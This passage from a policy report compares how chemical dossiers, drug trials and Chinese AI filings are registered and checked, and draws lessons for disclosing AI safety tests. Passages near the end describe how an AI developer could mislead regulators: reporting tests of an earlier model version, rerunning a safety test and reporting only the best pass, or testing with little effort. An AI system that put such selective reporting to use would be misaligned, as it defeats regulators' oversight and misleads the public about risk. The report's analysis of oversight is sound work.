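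ECHA's scientists examine whether the data meet the legal requirements only later, if at all. They had done this compliance check for 23.5% of all dossiers by the end of 2025, according to CIRS Group's *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations*. When they find a gap, they can order the company to supply the missing study by a deadline, but the company can usually keep selling the substance in the meantime.

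Under REACH's central rule, which supporters sum up as "no data, no market", a company that leaves a required field blank stays off the market, but one that fills the field with a poor study still gets a registration number. The German Environment Agency (2020) commissioned a legal study of both checks because evidence already showed that a significant share of dossiers did not meet the requirements.

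### What officials found in the dossiers

Much of that evidence came from Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR), working for the Environment Agency (UBA). In *REACH Compliance*, Springer, Herrmann and colleagues (2015) examined dossiers for substances in the highest band, 1,000 tonnes a year or more, that companies had registered by the first deadline in 2010. They used decision trees to check eight subjects, or endpoints, in each dossier, including mutations, repeated exposure, reproduction, toxicity to wildlife, and how the substance breaks down in the environment. Checking 1,932 dossiers took five months, according to ECHA's *Quality observations on dossiers* (2015), so there was little time for each. The researchers could evaluate 1,814 of them.

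Only one dossier passed on every endpoint. The researchers classed 58% as "non-compliant", meaning that at least one endpoint had neither the required information nor an acceptable substitute. They classed the other 42% as "complex" because they found no clear failure but their quick method left at least one endpoint unresolved. It would therefore be wrong to report all 1,813 dossiers that did not pass as failures.

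The 58% also sounds worse than it is, because a dossier with eight entries has eight chances to fail. About 11% of individual entries failed this first screening. If failures were independent, the share of dossiers with at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.11)^8 = 0.61,

which is close to the observed figure. Most of the failing dossiers fell short on only one or two endpoints. Springer and colleagues acknowledged that failing a whole dossier for one bad entry was a conservative approach, but defended it because these endpoints matter for health and the environment, and companies produce some of the substances in hundreds of thousands of tonnes. One bad entry can indeed be enough to hide a danger, if the missing study is the one that would have revealed it.

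Oertel, Maul and colleagues (2017), in *REACH Compliance*, returned to the same dossiers to examine the reasons companies had given for leaving out tests. Depending on the endpoint, between 12% and 61% of entries now failed, and between 19% and 56% passed. The rest remained unresolved, often because a company had used a non-standard study that would have taken too long to assess.

The most useful figures cover the next band down, 100 to 1,000 tonnes. Oertel, Menz and colleagues (2020), in *REACH Compliance*, screened 2,053 dossiers and checked a random sample of 500 more closely. On average across the eight endpoints, 45% of entries met the requirements, 24% did not, and 31% were unresolved. By the project's criteria, the share of compliant entries was therefore between 45% and 76%. Entries on toxicity to wildlife failed most often, at 46%, so at least 46% of the dossiers had a gap.

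ECHA's own checks found problems more often. By the end of 2013, the agency had checked over 1,000 dossiers from the first deadline and found at least one deficiency in 69% of them, its director of evaluation told a workshop recorded in BfR's *Data Availability in REACH Registrations*. In 2016, it opened 183 new checks and sent 168 requests for missing information, according to Citeline's *ECHA Report* (2017).

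| Check | Dossiers | How chosen | What could fail | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Springer and colleagues, 2015 | 1,814, from 1,000 tonnes | All main dossiers from the first deadline that the method could handle | Whole dossier | 58% (42% unresolved) |
| Oertel and colleagues, 2017 | The same | The same | One endpoint | 12–61% by endpoint |
| Oertel and colleagues, 2020 | 500, from 100 to 1,000 tonnes | At random | One endpoint | 24% on average (31% unresolved) |
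| ECHA, to 2013 | Over 1,000 | Mostly not at random | Whole dossier | 69% |
| ECHA, 2016 | 183 | Mostly not at random | Whole check | 168 requests for data |

Much of the difference arises because ECHA looks for dossiers that seem likely to have gaps, so a high failure rate partly reflects good targeting and cannot be applied to all dossiers. Its scientists also judge whether a study or an argument is sound, whereas the German researchers mostly judged whether it met formal criteria. When Springer and colleagues compared their results with ECHA's decisions on 31 of the same substances, the two largely agreed on health data.

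The lower band may have done better than the highest, where 33% of entries failed on average, because companies had more experience and guidance by the time they filed. Its requirements were also easier to meet, since it needs foetal studies in only one species, and 56% of entries on that endpoint passed. In the highest band, which starts at 1,000 tonnes, companies need studies in two species, and only 19% of entries passed.

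ECHA still regularly finds gaps in the data. It carried out 313 checks in 2024, as the National Law Review reported, and 214 in 2025. Product Safety Letter's *ECHA Faulted 208 for REACH Data in 2025* (2026) reports 208 requests for data in 2025. ECHA often takes more than a year to turn a check into a final request, so the 2025 figures don't give a reliable failure rate. The rate would be 97% if each request came from a different check that year. In Britain, which has run its own version of REACH since leaving the EU, six of 13 completed checks on newly registered substances led to draft decisions in 2025, according to HSE's *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)*.

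### Waivers and borrowed data

Companies rarely left an entry empty. In the 100-to-1,000-tonne band, they filed an accepted standard test of the substance itself for only 12% of entries. For another 57%, they gave a reason for omitting the test (a waiver) or offered substitute data. The law allows both. For example, a company need not test whether an inorganic substance biodegrades, and it may use results from a similar chemical if it can justify the comparison.

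Read-across, which means using a similar chemical's results, was the most common approach among the waivers and substitutes that Oertel and colleagues examined in 2020, at 34% on average. They accepted 61% of the read-across cases, rejected 17%, and could not decide on most of the others. They accepted a case if the company had filed a plausible justification and a standard study of the other chemical, but did not assess whether the comparison was scientifically valid. Small differences in structure can greatly affect toxicity. For example, hexane damages the nerves of workers who breathe it for long periods, while pentane, which has one fewer carbon atom, does not seem to.

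Some companies used another material's results without saying so. In the top band, the 2017 analysis compared the material tested in each key study with the registered substance, excluding studies that companies had openly filed as read-across. The two matched in 66% of the studies and differed in 28%, and the researchers could not tell in the remaining 6%. Some of the mismatches may have been read-across that companies did not label.

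The same problem could easily arise with AI. A developer might report tests of an earlier version, or of a model before its final round of training, as if they applied to the product on sale. An official could notice only if the filing identified exactly which version the developer had tested. Deciding whether two versions count as the same model may be harder still. This is difficult even with chemicals. When the researchers checked groups of companies that had jointly registered a substance with several main constituents, they could confirm for only half of the groups that every member had registered the same substance.

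Dossiers also had gaps in their information on how people and the environment are exposed to a substance. Of the 1,814 high-volume dossiers, 266 contained no assessment of environmental exposure even though the substance's hazard classification required one. A regulator reading such a file might learn that a substance was toxic to fish but not how much of it would reach a river.

The chemical industry objected. The German industry association, VCI (2015), published a detailed response to the first screening while the authorities were still analysing the complex cases. After the later results came out in 2018, Cefic, the European association, also issued a statement, and ECHA responded under the heading "Data on chemicals need to be improved", according to Food Packaging Forum's *Many REACH registrations non-compliant*. In 2019 Cefic started a voluntary programme for companies to review and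 improve their dossiers.

Companies can reasonably argue that REACH allows animal testing only as a last resort, so the lack of standard tests is partly by design. A non-standard study can also be scientifically sound, and Springer and colleagues accepted that some of the rules were ambiguous. But none of this excuses a missing justification or a study of the wrong material. The German results are good evidence that many companies did not do the required work, but much weaker evidence about how many of their substances are dangerous.

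### American notices without required tests

American law requires far less data at the outset. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), a company must send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a premanufacture notice at least 90 days before it starts making or importing a new chemical. The notice covers the chemical's identity, intended uses, expected volume, likely worker exposure and disposal. The law doesn't require tests, so most companies file no test results. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported an EPA estimate that only about 15% of notices included health or safety test data.

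The EPA's scientists make up for this by predicting a new chemical's hazards from its structure and from data on similar chemicals. Much of the evidence in both systems therefore comes from similar chemicals, but in America the regulator chooses the comparison, so a company can't pick a harmless one to make its own chemical look safe. However, the predictions take up the agency's time and produce no new measurements.

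The American approach gives companies a reason to avoid testing, because they must hand over results that show a problem but have nothing to hand over if they never test. Charnock and colleagues raised the same concern about AI developers. REACH reduces this incentive by requiring companies to explain why a test is missing.

Companies also kept much of what they filed from the public. About 95% of premanufacture notices contained some information claimed as confidential, according to the same 2005 audit. Companies could claim confidentiality for the chemical's name, and the EPA could not share confidential information even with state governments. Before 2016 the agency rarely challenged these claims because it had to challenge each one individually.

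The 2016 reform changed what happens when the data are missing. Previously, if the EPA took no action within the review period, the company could go ahead. Now the agency must make a finding on each new chemical, and if it has too little information to judge the risk, it must restrict the chemical until the company provides more. It often misses its 90-day deadline. Congress also let the EPA demand tests by order, without first writing a full regulation. The old procedure was so cumbersome that, by 2005, the agency had required tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals already in commerce when it began its reviews in 1979.

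Companies must now justify most confidentiality claims when they make them, and the claims generally expire after ten years unless the company renews them. The EPA can share protected information with state governments under certain conditions.

For AI, the American reform may be easier to copy than the European list of tests, because regulators could refuse to accept filings with too little safety information even without agreed evaluations. However, that would amount to an approval requirement and would demand much more of the regulator than New York's registration form does.

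### Removing the dead entries

The 2016 reform also made the EPA find out which chemicals in its TSCA inventory were still in use. The inventory began with those 62,000 chemicals and grew as companies introduced new ones. Companies did not have to report when they stopped making a chemical, so outdated entries accumulated for almost four decades. People routinely cited the total as the number of chemicals in American commerce.

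A 2017 rule required companies to notify the EPA of every listed chemical they had made or imported in the ten years to 21 June 2016. When the agency published the results in February 2019, 40,655 of the 86,228 chemicals on the inventory (47%) were active. The rest stayed on the list as inactive, and a company must now notify the EPA before bringing one back into use. About a fifth of the active chemicals had confidential identities, so the public still could not tell exactly what was on the market.

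Europe also produced an inflated list of chemicals within months. Before the first REACH deadlines, companies could pre-register a substance for free by filing a few basic details, which gave them up to ten more years to submit a full dossier. They had pre-registered about 143,000 substances by the end of 2008, but only about 21,500 had a full registration when the last deadline passed in 2018. Many companies had evidently pre-registered anything they might want to sell.

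AI models go out of use much faster than chemicals, so a model registry without a duty to report withdrawals would fill with outdated entries within a few years. The problem would be smaller for New York's list, which contains only a handful of companies. Outdated entries waste the time of officials deciding what to examine, though they do not conceal dangerous products. They also make the number of entries a poor measure of how much a regulator oversees.

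### What registration achieved

Europe had very little safety data on most chemicals before REACH. In 1999, the European Chemicals Bureau, a Commission body, surveyed the publicly available data on about 2,500 chemicals produced in large volumes. It found a full basic set for only 14% of them and no data for 21%. The law had treated chemicals already on the market in 1981 as acceptable by default, and officials had to justify action on each one.

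Companies have since had to assemble data on more than 20,000 substances. Much of this data already existed in company archives, where regulators could not see it, but some was new. In the band from 100 to 1,000 tonnes, 191 of the 2,053 dossiers contained a proposal for a new study of repeated exposure. Companies would probably have carried out few of these studies otherwise, because animal studies are expensive and the substances had long been on sale without them.

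Compliance checks bring in more data. ECHA considered 70% of the replies to its requests sufficient, according to Product Safety Letter, and asked national authorities to pursue the rest. It also thought that 15% might point to a need for risk controls. A dossier with a gap can still be useful, because the regulator can see from it what to ask for and whom to ask. But someone has to read the dossier first, so q partly depends on r, the share of filings that officials examine.

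Regulators have used the data to restrict substances. The Commission counts 11 restrictions since 2022 and six more in the final stages, according to EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026). It is hard to tell how many of these depended on registration, because the EU restricted chemicals before REACH too, and officials also draw on academic research, monitoring and data from other countries.

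### One solvent from dossier to restriction

N-methyl-2-pyrrolidone (NMP), a solvent used in paint strippers, electronics and wire coatings, is an example of what a dossier can contribute. The EU had already classified NMP as toxic to reproduction in 2009, so registration did not reveal the hazard. Officials still lacked a detailed account of who used it, how, and with how much exposure.

| Date | Step |
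|---|---|
| 30 November 2010 | Deadline for large producers and importers to register NMP |
| 20 June 2011 | ECHA adds it to the EU's list of substances of very high concern |
| 9 August 2013 | The Netherlands proposes a restriction |
| 2014 | ECHA's scientific and economic committees give their opinions |
| 18 April 2018 | The Commission adopts the restriction |
| 9 May 2020 | The restriction takes effect for most uses |
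| 9 May 2024 | It takes effect for wire coating |

Dutch officials used companies' own safety reports to work out how workers came into contact with the solvent NMP, and calculated that some would be exposed to too much. The Commission restricted NMP rather than banning it, and used the safety reports to help carry out the restriction. Companies may sell NMP only if their safety reports and data sheets adopt official limits on what workers breathe and on skin contact, and users must keep exposure below both. The limit for air is 14.4 milligrams per cubic metre, compared with 40 in the EU's earlier workplace guideline.

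Most users still did not have to comply until nine and a half years after the registration deadline, and the Commission's decision came four years and eight months after the Dutch proposal. The delay was partly due to a disagreement between two EU scientific committees about the safe level. NMP was just as toxic in 2020 as in 2010, so a late decision still protected people, but an AI developer would have replaced its model several times in that period.

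### The abandoned revision of REACH

The Commission announced in October 2020 that it would revise REACH, partly to improve dossier compliance. Ideas under discussion included registering some polymers and letting ECHA revoke the registration number of a company that persistently failed to supply adequate data. The Commission's internal scrutiny board rejected a draft on 26 September 2025. On 27 April 2026 the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, told members of the European Parliament that the proposal would not go ahead because companies needed legal certainty, according to the National Law Review.

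The Commission plans instead to amend the technical annexes through a committee procedure that does not reopen the main law. The annexes contain the data requirements, so the Commission can still change which tests companies file. According to Lorusso (2026), in *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?*, major reforms such as polymer registration no longer appear to be under consideration. C&I's *EU REACH regulation* reports that VCI welcomed the decision and called for less bureaucracy.

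According to EU Chemicals Platform's *Five years on* (2026), ECHA's latest five-year review, published in June 2026, describes better dossiers and more effective checks, but many substances still await full evaluation. SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026) notes that the review also lists data availability and quality among the remaining problems.

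Some substances are also missing from the filings. The Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026), a background paper for environment ministers, describes an enforcement project with 2,603 checks in 29 countries. One in three substances in imported mixtures lacked the required registration. Inspectors tend to look where they expect violations, so the share among all imports may be lower. ECHA can learn about an unregistered importer's products only from customs officers, inspectors or competitors. The paper includes a question for ministers about how to close this gap without the revision that was meant to address it.

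## What trial registration changed in drug research

An official reading a chemical dossier can usually see that a required study is missing, but may not be able to tell whether the company ran several studies and filed the most favorable one. For decades, readers of medical journals had the same problem with drug trials. Trial registration was the main remedy, and researchers have had time to measure some of its effects.

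### Hidden trials and convenient outcomes

Starting in the 1990s, the drug company Wyeth paid for a series of trials comparing its new antidepressant, Effexor, with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 trials funded only by Wyeth, but in only one of the three with other funding (Oostrom, *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, 2024). All the trials were double-blind, so neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking which drug.

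A company can build up a record like this without falsifying anything. It can leave disappointing trials unpublished, so that doctors see only the good ones. It can also measure many outcomes in one trial and, once the data are in, present the most favourable as the purpose of the study. Suppose a drug does nothing, and each outcome has a 2.5% chance of showing a statistically significant benefit by luck, which is the usual rate in a test that looks for both benefit and harm at the 5% level. If researchers measure 20 unrelated outcomes, the chance of at least one apparent benefit is

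1 − (1 − 0.025)^20 = 0.40.

Outcomes in the same trial tend to move together, so the real figure would be lower, but it could still be far above 2.5%.

Preregistration makes both practices easier to detect. The dated entry names the main outcome in advance, so readers can tell whether the trial was designed to test a finding in the published paper. The entry also proves that the trial existed, even if no paper follows, and a duty to post results can then make the unpublished findings available.

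Oostrom used registry entries to estimate how many trials were missing from the published record. The estimate started with a collection of antidepressant trials from a large review, which drew on registries, regulators' files and company data. Of 163 suitable trials preregistered between 2006 and 2010, the collection contained results for only 23%. That suggests there were about four trials for every one with results. The estimate was possible only because researchers had registered the trials before they knew the results.

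### From a journal policy to a federal rule

ClinicalTrials.gov was created under a 1997 law to help patients with serious illnesses find trials. In 2005, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors gave researchers a much stronger reason to use the database by making registration a condition of publication in its member journals. Trials starting from 1 July had to be registered before the first patient enrolled, and trials already under way had until 13 September. The editors couldn't fine anyone, but researchers need publications for their careers, and drug companies' sales staff show published trials to doctors.

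The 2007 law, the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act (FDAAA), added legal deadlines. The sponsor, usually the company or institution behind the trial, must register it within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. The sponsor must generally post results within a year of the primary completion date, when researchers collect the last data on the main outcome. The registration deadline is looser than the journals' deadline, but three weeks is rarely long enough to learn how a trial will turn out.

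Detailed regulations took effect in January 2017, and sponsors had until 18 April that year to comply. The regulations let a sponsor still seeking approval for a product delay posting results for up to two years, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026). Others can request an extension for good cause or, in extraordinary circumstances, a waiver.

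The law covers a small share of research. It leaves out observational studies, most studies of behaviour, and phase 1 drug trials, the small early trials that mainly test safety. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* (Califf, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) reports a preliminary FDA analysis in which under 15% of registered studies begun between January 2017 and January 2023 appeared to fall under the law. Outside the law, researchers often report late or not at all. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (Malički, Nachev and colleagues, 2025) followed 1,091 trials that reached primary completion between 2014 and 2017. Only 92 were legally required to report results. Five years later, almost a fifth of the 1,091 had no results anywhere, even in a conference poster.

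### Fewer successes in heart trials

Large trials of heart treatments provide striking evidence that registration changed reported results. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 trials of drugs and supplements that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute had funded, each at more than $500,000 a year. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only two (8%) of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials, and none of the earlier ones, had been registered before publication.

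In 12 of the 25 later trials, a cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome improved significantly, but the researchers could not present it as the main result. If they could have chosen their main outcome afterwards, between 12 and 14 of the trials (48–56%) could have reported a success, depending on whether the 12 included the two that had succeeded anyway. That range is close to the earlier 57%, which is a better reason than the fall in the success rate itself to think that fixing the outcome in advance mattered.

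Even so, Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that their design cannot show causation. Registration and publication date coincide perfectly in their sample, so nobody can separate the effect of registration from that of other changes around 2000. They ruled out some explanations, such as a switch to tougher comparisons, since 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo. Others remain plausible. Ordinary heart care had improved, which leaves a new treatment less to add. The institute had also become directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones.

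The dates also make it less clear how much the registry changed. Funding for 18 of the 25 later trials began before ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so many of them probably registered after they had started enrolling patients. Registering halfway through a blinded trial can still fix the main outcome before anyone knows the results. But the institute may already have been holding researchers to a written plan, in which case the registry would account for only part of the change.

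### Smaller advantages for sponsors

Oostrom's study rules out more alternative explanations because it compares trials of the same antidepressants and antipsychotics. Companies, universities and governments had tested many of these drugs against the same competitors. A drug appeared 0.17 standard deviations more effective when its own manufacturer sponsored the trial, from a base of 0.35.

The drug's dose, the length of the trial and the type of patient explained almost none of this advantage, but unpublished trials explained much more. Adding the 77 unpublished trials that Oostrom could find reduced the advantage by a fifth. It fell by about 90% under the assumption that researchers had run four trials for every one in the collection, although that estimate depends on what the missing trials would have shown.

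To see whether the advantage shrank after the journals' new condition, Oostrom compared sponsored and unsponsored results before and after 2005. A simplified version of the calculation is

y = G + βS + λT + δ(S × T) + ε.

Here y is a drug's reported efficacy, and G is the average for that drug in that comparison. S is 1 if the manufacturer sponsored the trial and 0 otherwise, T is 1 after 2005 and 0 before, and ε is the unexplained variation. The sponsor's advantage is β before 2005 and β + δ afterwards. General improvements in medical care would affect sponsored and unsponsored trials alike, so they would change λ but not δ. Oostrom found that δ was negative and statistically significant, so the sponsor's advantage shrank.

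This supports a causal interpretation better than the heart trials do, but other changes also affected sponsors specifically. The 2007 law required them to post results, and hiding unfavorable results became less acceptable. The advantage fell gradually and kept falling after 2007. It was also larger for the first drugs in a class than for later imitators, and recent trials may have included fewer of those first drugs.

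Oostrom also found that the sponsor's advantage was smaller in preregistered trials than in the rest, but the difference was significant only at the 10% level. The preregistered trials took place about ten years later on average, so the comparison is partly between two periods. Taken together, the results are good evidence that registration, compulsory reporting and public pressure jointly reduced sponsors' bias, but much weaker evidence about the effect of registration alone.

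The bias is large enough to matter for patients. Oostrom calculates that properly discounting sponsored results would reduce approvals of psychiatric drugs by about 10% and prescriptions by 8–18%, unless regulators and doctors already account for sponsorship.

### More filing, but not clearly more accuracy

It is easier to show that the law made sponsors file. In *Registration, publication, and outcome reporting among pivotal clinical trials*, Swanson, Johnston and Ross (2021) examined 165 trials that supported the FDA's approval of high-risk heart devices, such as stents and valves, and divided them by whether they finished before or after the law took effect in December 2007.

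| | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | 24 of 48 (50%) | 115 of 117 (98%) |
| Results posted in the registry | 7 of 48 (15%) | 98 of 117 (84%) |
| Published in a journal | 28 of 48 (58%) | 100 of 117 (85%) |
| Published main outcome matched the FDA's documents | 24 of 28 (86%) | 96 of 100 (96%) |
| Published interpretation matched the FDA reviewer's | 27 of 28 (96%) | 93 of 100 (93%) |

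This is also a before-and-after comparison, and the journals' condition had already given sponsors a reason to register. But the increase in registration is very large, and the law requires registration, so the law probably caused much of it. The rise in posted results is less impressive than it looks, because ClinicalTrials.gov began accepting summary results only in 2008, and sponsors of the earlier trials had nowhere to post results when those trials finished.

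Swanson and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the accuracy of published papers, but they had only 28 earlier publications and could easily have missed a modest improvement. Eight papers differed from the FDA reviewer in their interpretation, and all eight were more positive. The sample also includes only devices the FDA approved, so it leaves out the failures that a company would have most reason to hide.

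Evidence from other fields is mixed on whether registration makes results more trustworthy. In *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, Decker and Ottaviani (2023) examined pre-approval drug trials. Among trials that were not preregistered, they found a jump in the number of results at the 5% threshold for statistical significance, which suggests that researchers had adjusted their analyses or picked which results to report.

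In cancer research, however, *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found in 2009 that registered trials favoured the new drug as often as unregistered ones. This may be because companies registered the trials they expected to succeed. In psychology, *Preregistration in practice* compared studies that had earned a prize or badge for preregistration with similar studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies had larger samples but were just as likely to report positive results. Both comparisons covered only published work, so neither could show whether registration helped reveal failed studies.

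### Records that disagree

Even prominent trials often have registry records that don't match the journal article. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) compared the two for 94 large, late-stage (phase III) trials that leading journals published in 2016 or the first half of 2017. In 74% of the trials, at least one item differed or was reported in formats too different to compare.

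Many of the differences were small, such as a slightly different average age, so they don't show that three-quarters of these researchers had changed their account of the trial. Only one trial had a different main outcome in the two places. Another 19 had different results for the same outcome, perhaps because the researchers had updated their analysis but not the registry.

The records on safety were worse. Descriptions of serious adverse events, such as deaths and hospital admissions, matched in only 41 of the 93 trials that reported them in both places. They conflicted in 24, and Talebi and colleagues could not compare the other 28. A doctor who consults both sources may therefore be unable to tell how many patients came to harm. The sponsors of these trials had both posted results and published in a top journal, so the average trial is probably no better.

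### Missing results and unused fines

Many sponsors never post results. In April 2026, the FDA (2026) announced that 29.6% of the studies very likely to fall under the law had no results in the registry. It had written to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for over 3,000 trials whose results were missing or had not passed the registry's quality check. The FDA commissioner at the time, Marty Makary, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results "far too often".

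Wicks and Clissold (2026), two lawyers who write about the FDA, gave a more innocent explanation in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*. They attributed most failures to missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over who was responsible, and noted that some sponsors no longer exist. They may be right about most cases, though lawyers who advise sponsors have reason to interpret sponsors' failures charitably. Neither they nor Makary offered figures on motives, and a doctor reading the record is missing the same information whatever the motive.

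The FDA can fine sponsors only after notifying them twice. It first sends a preliminary notice asking the sponsor to correct the problem. If the sponsor doesn't, the agency can issue and publish a formal notice, which gives the sponsor 30 days to comply. After that, the fine can reach $10,000 a day, according to FDA slides. That is ten times New York's daily penalty for an AI developer that fails to file its disclosure statement.

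The FDA sent its first public notice of noncompliance, to Acceleron Pharma, in April 2021, more than 13 years after the law took effect. By April 2026 it had sent eight, along with 232 preliminary notices since 2013. In July 2026, the agency's public table, *Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions*, still showed no fine against any of the eight. In October, the agency sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex Pharma (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

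The FDA's preliminary notices seem to work. Califf and colleagues, three of whom worked at the agency, called them very effective for the trials concerned. UAEM, a campaign group that criticises the FDA for never imposing a fine, also considers them highly successful. But the agency sent only 232 in about 13 years. At that rate, it would need more than a century to reach the 2,200 companies and researchers it wrote to in March 2026. The mass reminder was therefore a sensible change, although it was only a request for voluntary compliance.

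When sponsors apply for approval, they must also certify with certain applications that they have met the registry's requirements, and knowingly making a false statement is a crime. Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals heightened enforcement focus on ClinicalTrials.gov compliance* (2026) considers prosecution highly unlikely. But an honest company with missing results may be unable to sign the form, which gives it a reason to post them before it applies. The certification gives the FDA no leverage over a company that has abandoned its product, and abandoned products are the most likely to have unfavourable results.

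### Why outsiders could keep count

Much of what the public knows about compliance comes from people with no official role. The Bennett Institute's website *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* lists overdue trials by name and ranks their sponsors. Its creators at the University of Oxford built it because the FDA was not publicly tracking compliance. In April 2025, the site showed results for 20,039 of 25,691 trials (78%), according to Malički and colleagues.

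Outsiders such as campaigners and journalists can find overdue trials without special access or scientific judgement because the entries are public, every trial has a permanent number, and the law sets a deadline that software can calculate from a date in the entry. Sponsors report that date themselves and could move it, but the registry keeps a public history of changes.

The registry still makes the job harder than necessary because it has no field showing whether the law covers a trial. Outsiders have to infer this from other details. The FDA can also consult confidential documents, which may be one reason its figure for missing results, 29.6%, is higher than the website's 22%.

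The permanent number is also less useful if researchers leave it out of their papers. In the California study, only 37% of articles included it in the abstract. When Swanson and colleagues first searched for publications, they relied too heavily on the registry's links and missed some papers. They had to search again by title, product and number of patients.

Counting overdue results is also much easier than judging whether the results are right. The website shows whether a sponsor has posted results, but results that describe side effects misleadingly still count as reported. Like ECHA's completeness check on chemical dossiers, this kind of monitoring mainly catches people who file nothing.

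### The comparison with AI evaluations

AI developers can run many tests privately and choose which to report, as drug companies could before 2005. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study led by Shivalika Singh, reports that Meta privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote on answers, before releasing its Llama 4 models in April 2025. Companies could withhold the scores they didn't like.

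The same freedom could make a dangerous model look safe. Suppose a model has only a one-in-five chance of passing a safety test, because the result varies from run to run. If the developer runs the test five times and reports only the best result, the chance of a reported pass is

1 − (1 − 0.2)^5 = 0.67.

The developer could report that result truthfully, and a regulator who read it carefully would still be misled.

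New York's transparency reports do little to prevent selective reporting, because developers don't have to list their tests in advance or say how many they ran. Outsiders can check whether a report was published by the release date, much as they check for overdue trial results, but they can't tell whether it is complete. Requiring developers to name their safety tests beforehand and report every result would apply the most useful part of trial registration to AI.

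Registration would be harder to enforce for AI evaluations than for drug trials, which are difficult to run in secret. Hospitals, ethics committees and often hundreds of patients know about a trial, and a late-stage trial costs $35 million on average, according to Oostrom. An AI developer can run an evaluation in an afternoon with a few employees, look at the result, and then register the test as if it had not yet been run. The registration date would prove little unless an outside evaluator ran the test or controlled access to it.

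The lack of agreed AI evaluations is another obstacle. Psychiatrists, by contrast, have used the same few depression scales for decades, so a reader knows what a change in the main outcome means. Oostrom notes that registries have arguably achieved less in economics, where researchers have fewer standard outcomes and no duty to preregister. AI evaluation currently looks more like economics in both respects. Developers often discover worrying behaviour only by exploring, so they cannot name every important test in advance. They could still label such findings as exploratory, as medical researchers do, and report them alongside the planned tests.

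The journals' power over researchers has no close equivalent in AI either. A developer can announce a model on its own website without an editor's permission. Large customers or governments could refuse to buy models without preregistered tests, but they would have to give up a product they want. A journal that rejects one paper has many others to print.

Perhaps the most important difference between drug trials and AI tests is that a careless AI test is more likely to give the developer the result it wants. A drug company has to demonstrate a benefit, and a trial that is too small will often fail to show one. An AI developer usually hopes to find no danger, and a weak test is more likely to miss it. A developer could register a test in advance, carry it out as promised and report it in full, yet learn almost nothing because its staff made little effort to draw out the model's abilities.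 A registry entry for an AI test would therefore have to specify how hard the testers will try (for example, how many attempts, with which tools and how much expert help) as well as what they will measure.

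## How China reviews filings before AI services launch

Before a new chatbot opens to the public in China, its developer gives officials accounts, and they question it themselves. This means they don't have to rely only on the tests that the developer chooses to report. China therefore offers the best evidence so far on what a regulator gains by reviewing AI filings before launch. However, English-language reports often use "registration" for three separate procedures, and officials test the product in only two of them.

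### Three procedures

Algorithm filing came first, starting in March 2022 with rules on recommendation algorithms, which decide what posts, videos or products a user sees. The company fills in an online form for the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, and uploads a security assessment it has written itself. In January 2023, further rules extended the filing requirement to services that generate text, speech, music or images, and to the companies that supply the technology behind them, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* by three lawyers at the firm Han Kun (解, 任 and 周, 2026).

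Algorithm filing doesn't fit very well with Pi and colleagues' description of the whole Chinese system as pre-market approval. Companies have ten working days after launch to file, according to the rule quoted in *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a Guangzhou government guide for local companies. Pi and colleagues themselves describe the check as procedural. However, some app stores refuse new apps without an algorithm filing number, so an app developer may need one before launch.

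Generative AI filing, which began in August 2023, is much closer to an approval requirement. Officials read the company's documents and test the model, first in the province and then in Beijing, and the service cannot launch until they are satisfied. Yet the 2023 measures on generative AI require companies only to carry out a security assessment and complete an algorithm filing. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for the offline rounds of consultation and testing. The strictest part of the system seems to have grown out of administrative practice, which may be why its details vary between provinces.

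Application registration (*dengji*) is a lighter procedure for services that call an already filed model without changing it. The company doesn't have to submit a safety assessment report. Pi and colleagues say that registration involves no substantive approval beforehand. But *生成式人工智能服务合规备案指南*, a guide by Chinese practitioners 崔, 范 and colleagues, describes provincial officials reviewing the documents and testing the product before the company gets a registration number.

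| | Algorithm filing | Generative AI filing | Application registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Algorithms that recommend, rank, search, filter, dispatch or generate | Models that a company has built or modified and offers to the public | Public services that call a filed model unchanged |
| Timing | Within ten working days after launch | Before launch | Before launch |
| Safety self-assessment | Yes | Yes, and longer | No |
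| Official check | Procedural, online | Documents and tests, provincial then central | Documents and tests, mainly provincial |

A chatbot company may need both an algorithm filing and a generative AI filing. 崔 and colleagues list confusion between the two as a common reason companies fail to file.

### Which services must file

All three procedures apply to services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", meaning services that could influence what people think or bring them together to act. The AI rules don't define the phrase, as Pi and colleagues point out, but the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security had already explained it in a 2018 rule on security assessments. That rule covers forums, chat groups, livestreams and similar services, and any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or could mobilise people for a particular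 activity.

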